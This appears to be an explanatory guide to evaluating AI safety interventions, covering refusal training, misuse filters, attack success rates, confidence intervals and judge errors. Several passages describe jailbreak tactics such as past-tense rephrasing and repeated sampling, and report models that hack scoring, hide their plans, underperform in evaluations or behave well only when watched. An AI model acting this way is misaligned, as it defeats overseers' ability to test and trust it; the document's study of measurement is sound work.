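# How to evaluate safety interventions whose effects are hard to measure or standardise

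## What makes a safety intervention hard to evaluate

A safety intervention is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers of these systems use many interventions at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes 17 kinds of technical safeguard, from removing dangerous material from training data to watermarking what a model writes, and lists even more organisational practices.

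Evaluators, who may sit on a developer's own release committee or work for a regulator or a large customer, have to decide how far to rely on the developer's claims that its safety interventions work. The evidence for such claims is often limited. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well safeguards hold up across the real uses of AI systems. They describe the dilemma this creates for policymakers, who can entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Evaluators face the same dilemma on a smaller scale with every claim they assess.

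### Four interventions

Refusal training changes the model itself by teaching it to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond by disguising their requests. They write in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data, or they split a large task into harmless-looking pieces. So developers also construct their own attacks and train the model to refuse them, a practice called adversarial training.

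A misuse filter is a separate program that screens the user's messages, the model's answers, or both, and blocks what looks dangerous without changing the model itself.

Training against deception targets models that give false answers or fake their results. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) gives the example of software that should make a website faster but instead falsifies its loading times. One remedy it mentions is a random audit, in which reviewers try extra hard to find the right answer to a question and penalise the model if it gave a wrong answer they would otherwise have believed.

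An internal incident-reporting procedure sets out whom an employee must tell after seeing a system misbehave, and what happens next, without changing any software. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, counts such procedures as part of a system's safety. It notes that when a company discovers concerning behaviour, the resulting risk depends partly on whether internal processes bring the issue to senior leadership.

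### Noise, missing standards and evidence out of reach

These are all hard to quantify because repeated tests give different results, each developer measures in its own way, and outsiders cannot check some of the evidence.

The noise is clearest in refusal training. A language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the particular draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels on different runs. For one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs only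 92.5% of the time.

These percentages come from small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they can't be assumed to hold for leading systems. The instability was also concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether a model should refuse. Larsen rated 89% of the copyright requests as unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Errors on single requests partly cancel in an average over hundreds. But if a tester asks a model 30 dangerous questions once each and it refuses them all, it might still answer some of them if asked again.

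Larsen's study also gives a small example of a missing standard for what counts as a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests changed label when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and 27.3% did when Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the same rubric. More runs cannot settle which figure is right, because the two judges classify refusals differently.

Testing misuse filters involves even more such choices. Developers commonly test them by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, and Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools can all change the outcome. The number of tries alone can change it substantially. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update from November of that year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that attackers with ten tries still got past models' safeguards about half of the time.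 If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Two developers with equally good filters could therefore publish attack success rates of 7% and 52% if one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

The companies' risk scales do not correspond either. In the versions that the 2026 report compares, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical, Nvidia scores models from 1 to 5, and xAI sets thresholds on public benchmarks. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". He attributes this partly to the properties being measured. Unlike length, a model's robustness or honesty has no agreed unit or calibrated instruments, so testers infer it from indirect signs,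 which can change with the context.

The incident-reporting procedure is the clearest case of evidence that outsiders cannot see, because the incidents, the messages about them and the decisions that followed all stay inside the company. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 update, cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls on paper corresponded to real-world outcomes. Publishing the number of incident reports would be of limited help, since it can rise either because there are more incidents or because staff have become more willing to report them.

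When an intervention is meant to prevent a rare event, even insiders struggle to get evidence that it works. Suppose a disaster would strike once in 20 years on average, and a procedure halves that rate. The probability of a year without a disaster is then about 98% with the procedure and 95% without it, so one disaster-free year is almost no evidence that the procedure works.

These difficulties often occur together but need different remedies. Repeating a test reduces noise, but it doesn't help if a developer defines success privately. Even with a shared definition, outsiders still wouldn't have access to the company's incident log.

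### Karnofsky's four reasons

Noise, missing standards and closed files would make any complicated product hard to evaluate. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a problem more specific to AI, which is that a system may look safe in a test without being safe afterwards. He wished that AI safety research could resemble car safety research. A crash test gives a fairly good indication of what happens in a real crash, drivers can try a new car on quiet roads, and a fault that goes unnoticed usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why AI may not work like that, each with an analogy.

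The "Lance Armstrong problem" is named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while drug rules disqualified many of his rivals; his own doping came out years later. Karnofsky gives three possible explanations for why a developer might find fewer deceptive incidents after changing a model's training. The model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at calculating when it would get caught, so that it deceives only when it would not. He adds that the last outcome could still be useful where audits are frequent. There is some evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. Song and colleagues describe a system that exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it learned to obscure its plans.

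How an AI system behaves while people can modify it or shut it down may reveal little about how it would act if it held the power itself. King Lear faced a similar problem when he judged his daughters' love while he still had a kingdom to give away. In the Cold Takes version of his essay, Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company through independent road tests and by understanding the device, and he doubts that either method would work for AI. Nobody should test a system by giving it a real opportunity to disempower people, and a model's internal workings are hard to interpret.

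The "lab mice problem" was that the systems of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour researchers most wanted to study, such as deceiving a supervisor. This is now the most outdated of the reasons that safety interventions are hard to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperform during evaluations, and they find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Researchers can therefore study such behaviour in present models, but they still have to guess how far the results extend to more capable ones.

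Karnofsky's last analogy is first contact with extraterrestrials. AI systems far more capable than humans could defeat every method that worked before, without anyone noticing. He was not confident either way about whether this will happen.

How much each of these problems matters depends on the claim being evaluated. The Armstrong problem matters most for a claim about one model over its next six months of use. The lab mice and first contact problems matter when a developer claims that a training method works and intends to rely on it for much more capable successors.

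### From test score to behaviour to harm

People want safety interventions to reduce harm, such as fraud or attacks with biological weapons, but developers mostly report test scores. A test uses a chosen rule to score a sample of the system's behaviour under chosen conditions. Behaviour is harmful if it can lead to harm, such as giving workable instructions to an attacker. A better score means less harm only if the score tracks behaviour in real use and that behaviour affects how much harm occurs.

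A test score is a poor guide to a model's behaviour when the test differs from real use in a way that matters. Bengio and colleagues mention that rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense was enough to get around some safety training, so a model that refuses most present-tense requests can still be easy to misuse. They also cite a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Song and colleagues name three ways a test can go wrong. It lacks internal validity if it measures test-taking tricks instead of the ability in question, external validity if its results do not carry over to deployment, and construct validity if it misses the concept it is meant to measure,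 such as deception.

How much harm a model's behaviour causes depends on the world outside the model. If a filter blocks instructions that any library holds, harmful behaviour falls but harm stays about the same. An attacker may also turn to another company's model. And because developers layer safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, the value of each layer depends on the others. A filter adds almost nothing if it catches only requests the model would have refused anyway, however well it scores alone. Another filter with a much lower score may prevent most of the remaining harm because it catches the few requests that get past refusal training.

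### Claimed gain, credited gain and the order of work

Evaluators compare a system that has the intervention with a baseline, which is the same system tested in the same way without it. The claimed gain is the reduction in harm or harmful behaviour that the developer says the intervention produced. Suppose the judge counts 30% of attempts to draw out harmful behaviour as successful without refusal training, and 10% with it. This share is called the attack success rate, and the developer claims a gain of 20 percentage points.

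Baselines are easy to get wrong. The 2025 update plots the success rates of attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the rates fall somewhat over time. But the plot compares different models, so it doesn't show how much any one intervention contributed.

The credited gain is the part of the claimed gain that the evaluator is willing to rely on in a decision, and the discount is the rest. An evaluator who credits 8 of 20 claimed points has applied a discount of 12. The discount should depend on how weak the evidence is, so even an honest developer will face one if its test is noisy. Better measurement shrinks the discount. Song and colleagues expect that a proper science of measurement for AI risk would reduce the need for large safety margins. If evaluators credit nothing until the proof is complete, they treat a company with a good but poorly measured filter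 the same as a company with no filter.

The evaluator starts with the wording of the claim, because nobody can measure "safer" until the developer names the behaviour, the situations and the scoring rule. The evaluator then measures against the baseline, with enough runs to tell a gain from chance. A clear difference may still arise because the model recognises the test or the developer trained on it, so the evaluator has to find out what changed, and then judge any evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. The evaluator has enough information to set a discount only after these steps, and several methods exist for doing so. The decision follows, along with a report that includes the remaining uncertainty. Developers will learn the discount rule and adapt to it, so the evaluator also has to consider what the rule encourages them to build and measure.

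## Stating the claimed gain so that it can be tested and compared

Suppose a developer announces that a new round of refusal training "makes our assistant safer". When an evaluator asks what that means, the developer explains that it is worried about fraud and has a large pool of prompts asking for help with scams. Before the training, it drew 1,000 of these prompts at random and sent each one to the assistant once. Another language model judged the answers and marked 80 as violations because they gave usable help. After the training, the developer drew a separate 1,000 prompts from the same pool and found 20 violations. It claims a gain of 75%.

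In this invented case, the violation rate falls from 8% to 2%, which is a relative reduction of 75% and an absolute reduction of 6 percentage points. A fall from 0.8% to 0.2% would also be a 75% reduction, but it would prevent only a tenth as many violations. The evaluator should therefore record both rates, so that readers can calculate either the relative or the absolute reduction.

### From "safer" to a target quantity

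The announcement is too vague to test, but the company's longer answer comes close to naming a target quantity, the exact quantity a test should estimate (statisticians call it the estimand). Here it is the violation rate across the whole pool, and the 2% is an estimate of it from 1,000 prompts. To define the target quantity fully, the developer has to make six choices, any of which could change the result.

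| | The fraud developer's choice | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Giving usable help with a scam | Giving any information about scams |
| Situations | Single messages from the company's pool | Long conversations, or requests as real users send them |
| Attacker's resources | Plain requests, with no disguise | Software that rewrites a request until it works |
| Scoring rule | Violation or no violation | A scale of severity |
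| Baseline | The same assistant just before the new training | A version with no safety training at all |
| Repeated attempts | One answer per prompt | A violation if any of ten answers helps |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express most of these choices as a threat model with three parts. A criterion *s* decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker, a distribution *D* describes the requests that matter, and a set of conditions *C* covers the attacker's resources and constraints. If the attacker gets one answer per request from a system *L*, the target quantity is

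α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ], with the request P drawn from D.

α is the probability that the system's answer to a randomly drawn request meets the criterion. The criterion represents what an expert would decide by applying the definition correctly, and the judge used in the test only approximates that decision. If a developer defines a violation as whatever its judge flags, none of the judge's decisions can count as errors.

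A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine counting an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule without error, but it has nothing to do with safety. The fraud developer's criterion is more sensible but open to dispute. If the assistant refuses to write a scam email but explains in general terms how such emails work, someone has to decide whether that is usable help, preferably before seeing the results.

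### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

People mostly use attack success rates to make comparisons, such as between a system before and after an intervention or between two companies' systems. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the evidence often doesn't support the conclusions people draw from these comparisons. They set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a comparison to be meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two quantities the rates are meant to measure. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate validly measures its intended quantity.

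They illustrate conceptual coherence with a drug trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would not improve this comparison, because the new treatment has had one less year to fail.

Similar comparisons appear in research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, against 31% for a rival method. But the rival got one answer per request, while Huang and colleagues collected 392 (eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words) and used a scoring program to choose the most promising one for the judge. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer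 among 392 would be about 98%. The 89% and the 31% measure different quantities, so they don't show which method is stronger.

### One attempt against the best of many

To find out how much the number of tries had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. For the 13B model, about 20% of individual answers succeeded, and this share hardly changed except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 answers rose with temperature.

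An average success rate of 20% can come from very different patterns. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, making 49 tries at each request does no better than making one. If instead every request has a 20% chance on each try, 49 tries at each will almost certainly succeed at least once on all 100. Raising the temperature moved the model from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any given try, but fewer had practically no chance.

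In a further experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. Chouldechova's team sent each request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating a request seems to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Llama 2 is too old for us to infer much about current systems from its success rates, but with them too, more tries raise the chance of at least one success.

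It also applies to the fraud developer's claim. If every prompt in the pool had the same chance of success on each independent try, the gain would depend heavily on how persistent the scammer is:

| Tries per prompt | Success rate before | Success rate after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 75% |
| 10 | 57% | 18% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 13% |

At the other extreme, 8% of the prompts always succeeded before the training and 2% always succeed now. The gain is then 75% for any number of tries. The developer sent each prompt only once, so its results fit both possibilities. An evaluator can ask it to rerun a sample of prompts many times. The evaluator also has to decide how many tries match the threat. A scammer who can retry for free is closer to the bottom row, while one who loses their account after a few suspicious requests is closer to the top.

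The name of a metric doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%.

The origin of the attacks also matters, because attackers may tune them on the system being tested or reuse attacks built for another system. If the fraud developer collected prompts that had fooled the old assistant and replayed them on the new one, the success rate would probably fall even if new attacks worked as well as before.

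### Whether the test measures its target

Even if two target quantities are comparable, the prompts may not match the definition. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI. The models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. These rates are less alarming than they seem, because the requests include questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

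Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would not have broken it on any reasonable reading. Many of the requests were only questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign scripts. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

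The fraud developer's pool might have the same defect. Perhaps 60 of the original 80 violations were answers to people who wanted to know how a scam works so they could avoid it. Training the assistant to refuse these people would reduce the count from 80 to 20 without making anyone safer. An evaluator can check for this by reading a random sample of the prompts and of the answers that the judge marked as violations.

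Comparisons between types of harm need similar care, because the requests in one category may be much easier to fulfil than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if each set of requests is representative of what users send. The judge also has to match the definition. If it makes more errors on one system than on another, it can create a false difference between them.

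### What safety benchmarks usually report

Many developers and researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark's designers make some of these choices for everyone who uses it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and the papers of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for "benchmark" together with words such as "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming". They coded the relevant papers in batches. New papers stopped revealing new patterns at about 160, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. One team member coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

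Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) used a pass/fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their scale. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model responded to a single message instead of taking part in a conversation. Yu and colleagues did not sample randomly, and they describe the exact counts as indicative. The true share of pass/fail benchmarks could well differ from 79%, but it would have to be much lower for them to be unusual.

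Pass/fail rates are popular because they are easy to compute and explain, but they treat all failures as equal. The fraud developer counts a clumsy scam email and a complete plan for emptying pension accounts as one violation each. If the new training stopped only the clumsy emails, a 75% fall in violations might hardly reduce the harm.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

An overall failure rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test, which may be nothing like the mix in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often harmful content gets through in each category with a simple formula:

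exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real requests that belong to the category. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, their appendix gives refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism. These are close, but the exposures are 0.0115 and 0.0012. Sexual content gets through almost ten times as often, mainly because about 5.9% of requests concern it, compared with 0.8% for violence.

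A table in the main text makes violence look like the larger exposure, apparently because it swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results. Sexual content is the larger exposure whichever way the refusal rates are assigned. Even with the refusal rates as printed in that table, the paper's formula gives about 0.009 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593) and 0.0015 for violence (0.194 × 0.0079).

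Weighting can also reverse a ranking. In the same data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in three of the four categories. The exception was sexual content, where Opus refused 69% of requests and Llama 80%. These requests are so common that Opus has the higher total exposure across the four categories, at about 2.0% of all requests compared with 1.4% for Llama. This doesn't establish which model is safer, because exposure doesn't account for severity, and one set of instructions for an attack may matter more than many sexual stories.

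The fraud developer's gain could shrink for the same reason. Suppose half of its prompts ask for phishing emails and half for fake investment websites, and that phishing violations fell from 70 to 10 while investment violations stayed at 10. If 90% of real scammers want investment websites and the rest want phishing emails, the violation rate weighted by real demand fell only from 3.2% to 2.0%, a gain of about 38%.

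Yu and colleagues also sketch how to estimate harm from exposure, using the cost of copyright violations for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate (0.6%), the share of requests that are jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment (about 0.2%), the number of requests per year (3.65 million) and a typical award of $31,591. They get roughly $10,000 a year, which they present only as an order of magnitude.

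Even that may be too precise. They had no data on how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they used the rate for all jailbreaks. Their typical award is also an average on a logarithmic scale, but calculating an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the reported spread, the ordinary average is more than ten times higher.

### Results before and after the intervention

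A low violation rate after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention caused it. The fraud assistant might produce few useful scams because it is bad at writing them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report test results from before and after "mitigation", their term for safety interventions. The first test measures the dangerous capabilities of a model that refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they may have to build this "helpful-only" version specially. The second test measures how often the finished system complies with dangerous requests.

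Results on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its refusals can together lead to a different decision from either alone. If a model has no dangerous capabilities, it may be safe to release even if it refuses little, but the company should improve its safeguards before it builds something more capable. If a model is dangerous but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it through a controlled interface, but should then prevent attackers from obtaining its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a model is dangerous and often complies with harmful requests, it is unfit for any release.

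In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured capability and compliance separately in four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability with multiple-choice chemistry questions that the finished models were willing to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% right. When sent 39 requests that were more openly dangerous, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on the chemistry questions, at 55% and 45%. The researchers applied limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They stress that these limits are arbitrary. The compliance rates are also rough, because they come from only 39 requests.

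Companies rarely published both kinds of result when Bowen and colleagues surveyed them in early 2025. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, and Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5.

These two tests do not yet give a measured gain, because a compliance rate can't be subtracted from a score on chemistry questions. The evaluator needs results from the same test on both versions. The helpful-only model is also the wrong baseline for a single intervention. Earlier safety training had already brought the fraud assistant's compliance rate down to 8%, so the new round accounts only for the drop from 8% to 2%. If a helpful-only version complied with 90% of the prompts, using it as the baseline would credit the new round with a reduction of about 98%. The helpful-only result is useful for estimating what an attacker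 could do after getting past every safeguard.

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests even if the company can already justify release by showing that the model can't do serious harm. The refusal results show whether the same safeguards might protect a more capable successor. That is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker one for a company that plans to replace its safeguards anyway. They also acknowledge that building a helpful-only model creates a security risk, and they recommend strict limits on access. They designed their proposal for misuse by people. If a model deceives its testers, capability tests may reveal little about how dangerous it is.

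### When two developers' figures cannot be compared

Suppose a rival of the fraud developer gives its red-teamers ten tries at each prompt and reports that training halved the attack success rate, from 40% to 20%. The fraud developer has the larger relative reduction (75% against 50%) and the lower final rate (2% against 20%), but neither figure shows that its assistant is safer. A ten-try rate of 20% could correspond to a single-try rate anywhere from 2.2% to 20%, depending on how success is spread across the prompts. The companies also used different prompts and judges.

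The best remedy is to rerun both systems under one protocol, with the same definition of a violation, the same number of tries and the same resources for the attacker. The prompts should be new to both companies, because the comparison is unfair if one of them has trained on the test. The procedures don't always have to be identical. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French tests need different prompts but a shared definition of toxicity.

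Good records can sometimes replace part of a rerun. If the rival kept all ten answers to each prompt, an evaluator can compute its single-try rate from them, but can't compute a ten-try rate from the first developer's single answers.

The evaluator may be unable to rerun the tests because a company refuses access or no longer has the old version of its model. The evaluator can then compare each system only with its own baseline, and only if the developer tested both versions in the same way. This could support the conclusion that each company's training reduced violations on its own test. It would not show whose training worked better, because the relative gain can fall from 75% to 13% if only the number of tries changes.

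If someone still wants to know which assistant is safer, the evaluator should publish both sets of figures with their protocols and decline to rank them. A ranking could reward whichever company set itself the easier test. A customer who has to choose between the assistants would do better to try both on the fraud requests it expects to face.

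## Estimating the gain from noisy tests

The fraud developer counted 80 violations in 1,000 prompts before its new refusal training and 20 in another 1,000 afterwards, so it claims a gain of 75%. A different sample of prompts, or a second run of the same ones, would have given somewhat different counts. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that most published language model scores lacked one.

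### An interval for the fraud developer's gain

The calculation starts from the risk ratio, which is the violation rate after the training divided by the rate before it. Here it is 2% / 8% = 0.25, and the gain is one minus this ratio. Chance errors in a ratio are lopsided, because it can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. The errors in its natural logarithm are roughly symmetrical, with a typical size (the standard error) of about

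√(1/80 − 1/1000 + 1/20 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.246.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.48 on the logarithmic scale. Since e^0.48 is about 1.62, the limits for the risk ratio are 0.25 / 1.62 ≈ 0.15 and 0.25 × 1.62 ≈ 0.40. The interval for the gain is therefore about 60% to 85%. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large, but the developer can't tell a gain of 65% from one of 80%.

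The largest term under the square root is 1/20, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of violations after the training. If the developer sent another 1,000 prompts to the new version and the rate stayed the same, the interval would narrow to 64–83%. Sending them to the old version instead would hardly change the interval.

### Prompts that share a template

This calculation treats every prompt as independent. Suppose the evaluator discovers that the developer drew 100 scam templates for each test and used ten versions of each, changing only details such as the name of the bank. If the assistant helps with one version, it will probably help with the others, so the evaluator learns less from ten versions than from ten unrelated prompts.

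Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance (the square of the standard error). For groups of equal size it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of prompts that share one. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.8, from 0.246 to 0.41, and the interval for the gain widens to 44–89%. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 360 independent ones.

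The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated correlations for two well-known tests. Among maths problems generated from the same template, the correlation was about 0.74. Among programming tasks from the same software project, it was typically 0.034. Neither test measures refusals, but they show how wide the range can be:

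| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Interval for the fraud developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60% to 85% |
| 0.034 | 1.3 | 57% to 86% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 44% to 89% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 5% to 93% |

Qiu also checked what happens when testers ignore the dependence between problems from the same template. When he drew 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When he drew ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that assumed independence were no wider in the second case, and only 51% of these nominal 95% intervals contained the true score.

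Such tests are not rare. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9, so its thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. As a result, three leading models that score within a point of each other are statistically indistinguishable.

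The evaluator should draw more templates with fewer versions of each, or at least widen the interval. If a test has many templates, the evaluator can estimate the correlation from the results. A handful of templates is too few for this, so Qiu takes the correlation from a pilot or from earlier results on the same test. Intervals widened in this way captured the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the more concentrated maths tests. But the method failed when he counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, the widened intervals then captured the true score only 76% of the time. An evaluator who estimates how often an attack succeeds within ten tries therefore can't assume that a correction checked on single tries will work.

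### Pairing prompts and repeating answers

The fraud developer drew separate prompts for its two tests, so part of the difference could come from the second set being easier to refuse. It could have avoided this by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the results prompt by prompt. In the best case, where every prompt that fooled the new version also fooled the old one, this would have narrowed the interval from 60–85% to 63–83%. The benefit is usually larger when prompts share templates, because an easy template affects both versions alike.

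The developer can also collect several answers to each prompt. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second part of the variance, which comes from the answers. If every fraud prompt has the same 8% chance of success, all the noise comes from the answers, and sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance to a tenth. If 8% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, sampling more answers per prompt doesn't reduce the variance.

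In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both parts of the noise across many tests and pairs of models. When he compared two models on the same questions, noise from the answers was typically the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two average models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if they answer separate questions once each. Using the same questions for both models reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

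Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test. An assistant that helps a scammer in 30% of its answers to some prompt might never do so at temperature zero, and the test would miss a weakness that real users can exploit.

Sampling several answers per prompt also makes it easy to miscount. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 2, a 2023 model. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful output in four cases. If this means four of the 328 prompts, the interval for the share of prompts that can produce harm is 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual answers, but the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful can't be calculated from this count. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026)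 can handle the arithmetic of grouping and pairing, but only if the developer records which prompt and template each answer belongs to.

### Errors by the judge

More prompts do nothing about a judge that mislabels answers. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the fraud developer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and that the true violation rate fell from 8% to 2%. On average, 1,000 answers from each version would give these results:

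| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 80 | 20 |
| Real violations that the judge flags | 64 | 16 |
| Harmless answers that it flags by mistake | 18 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 82 (8.2%) | 36 (3.6%) |

The true gain of 75% appears as 57% because the judge raises about the same number of false alarms in both tests, and safety training cannot remove them.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a correction that epidemiologists devised in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

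true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the new version this gives (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.02, as it should. But the correction is fragile when violations are rare. If this judge had flagged 2% of answers, the formula would return a true rate of zero, or a negative rate if the specificity were 97%. The evaluator has to estimate the specificity from human-labelled answers. If the judge wrongly flags 4 out of 200 harmless answers, its specificity could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this extra uncertainty.

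A simpler approach is for people to read everything the judge flagged. In the table, this removes the 18 and 20 false alarms and leaves 64 and 16 violations. Both rates are still too low because the judge missed some violations, but their ratio gives the correct gain of 75%. If there are too many flagged answers to read, the evaluator can read a sample of them to estimate the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real violations. Each version needs its own sample, because precision here falls from 78% to 45% even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

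Reading the flagged answers gives the right ratio only if the judge misses the same share of violations in both versions. Suppose the training only taught the assistant to add warnings to its answers. The assistant helps scammers as often as before, but the warnings lower the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 20%. The judge then flags 16 real violations and 18 harmless answers, almost exactly what it would flag if the training had worked. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by also reading a random sample of the answers that the judge did not flag. A sample of 100 would contain about seven violations if the training only added warnings, and probably none if it worked.

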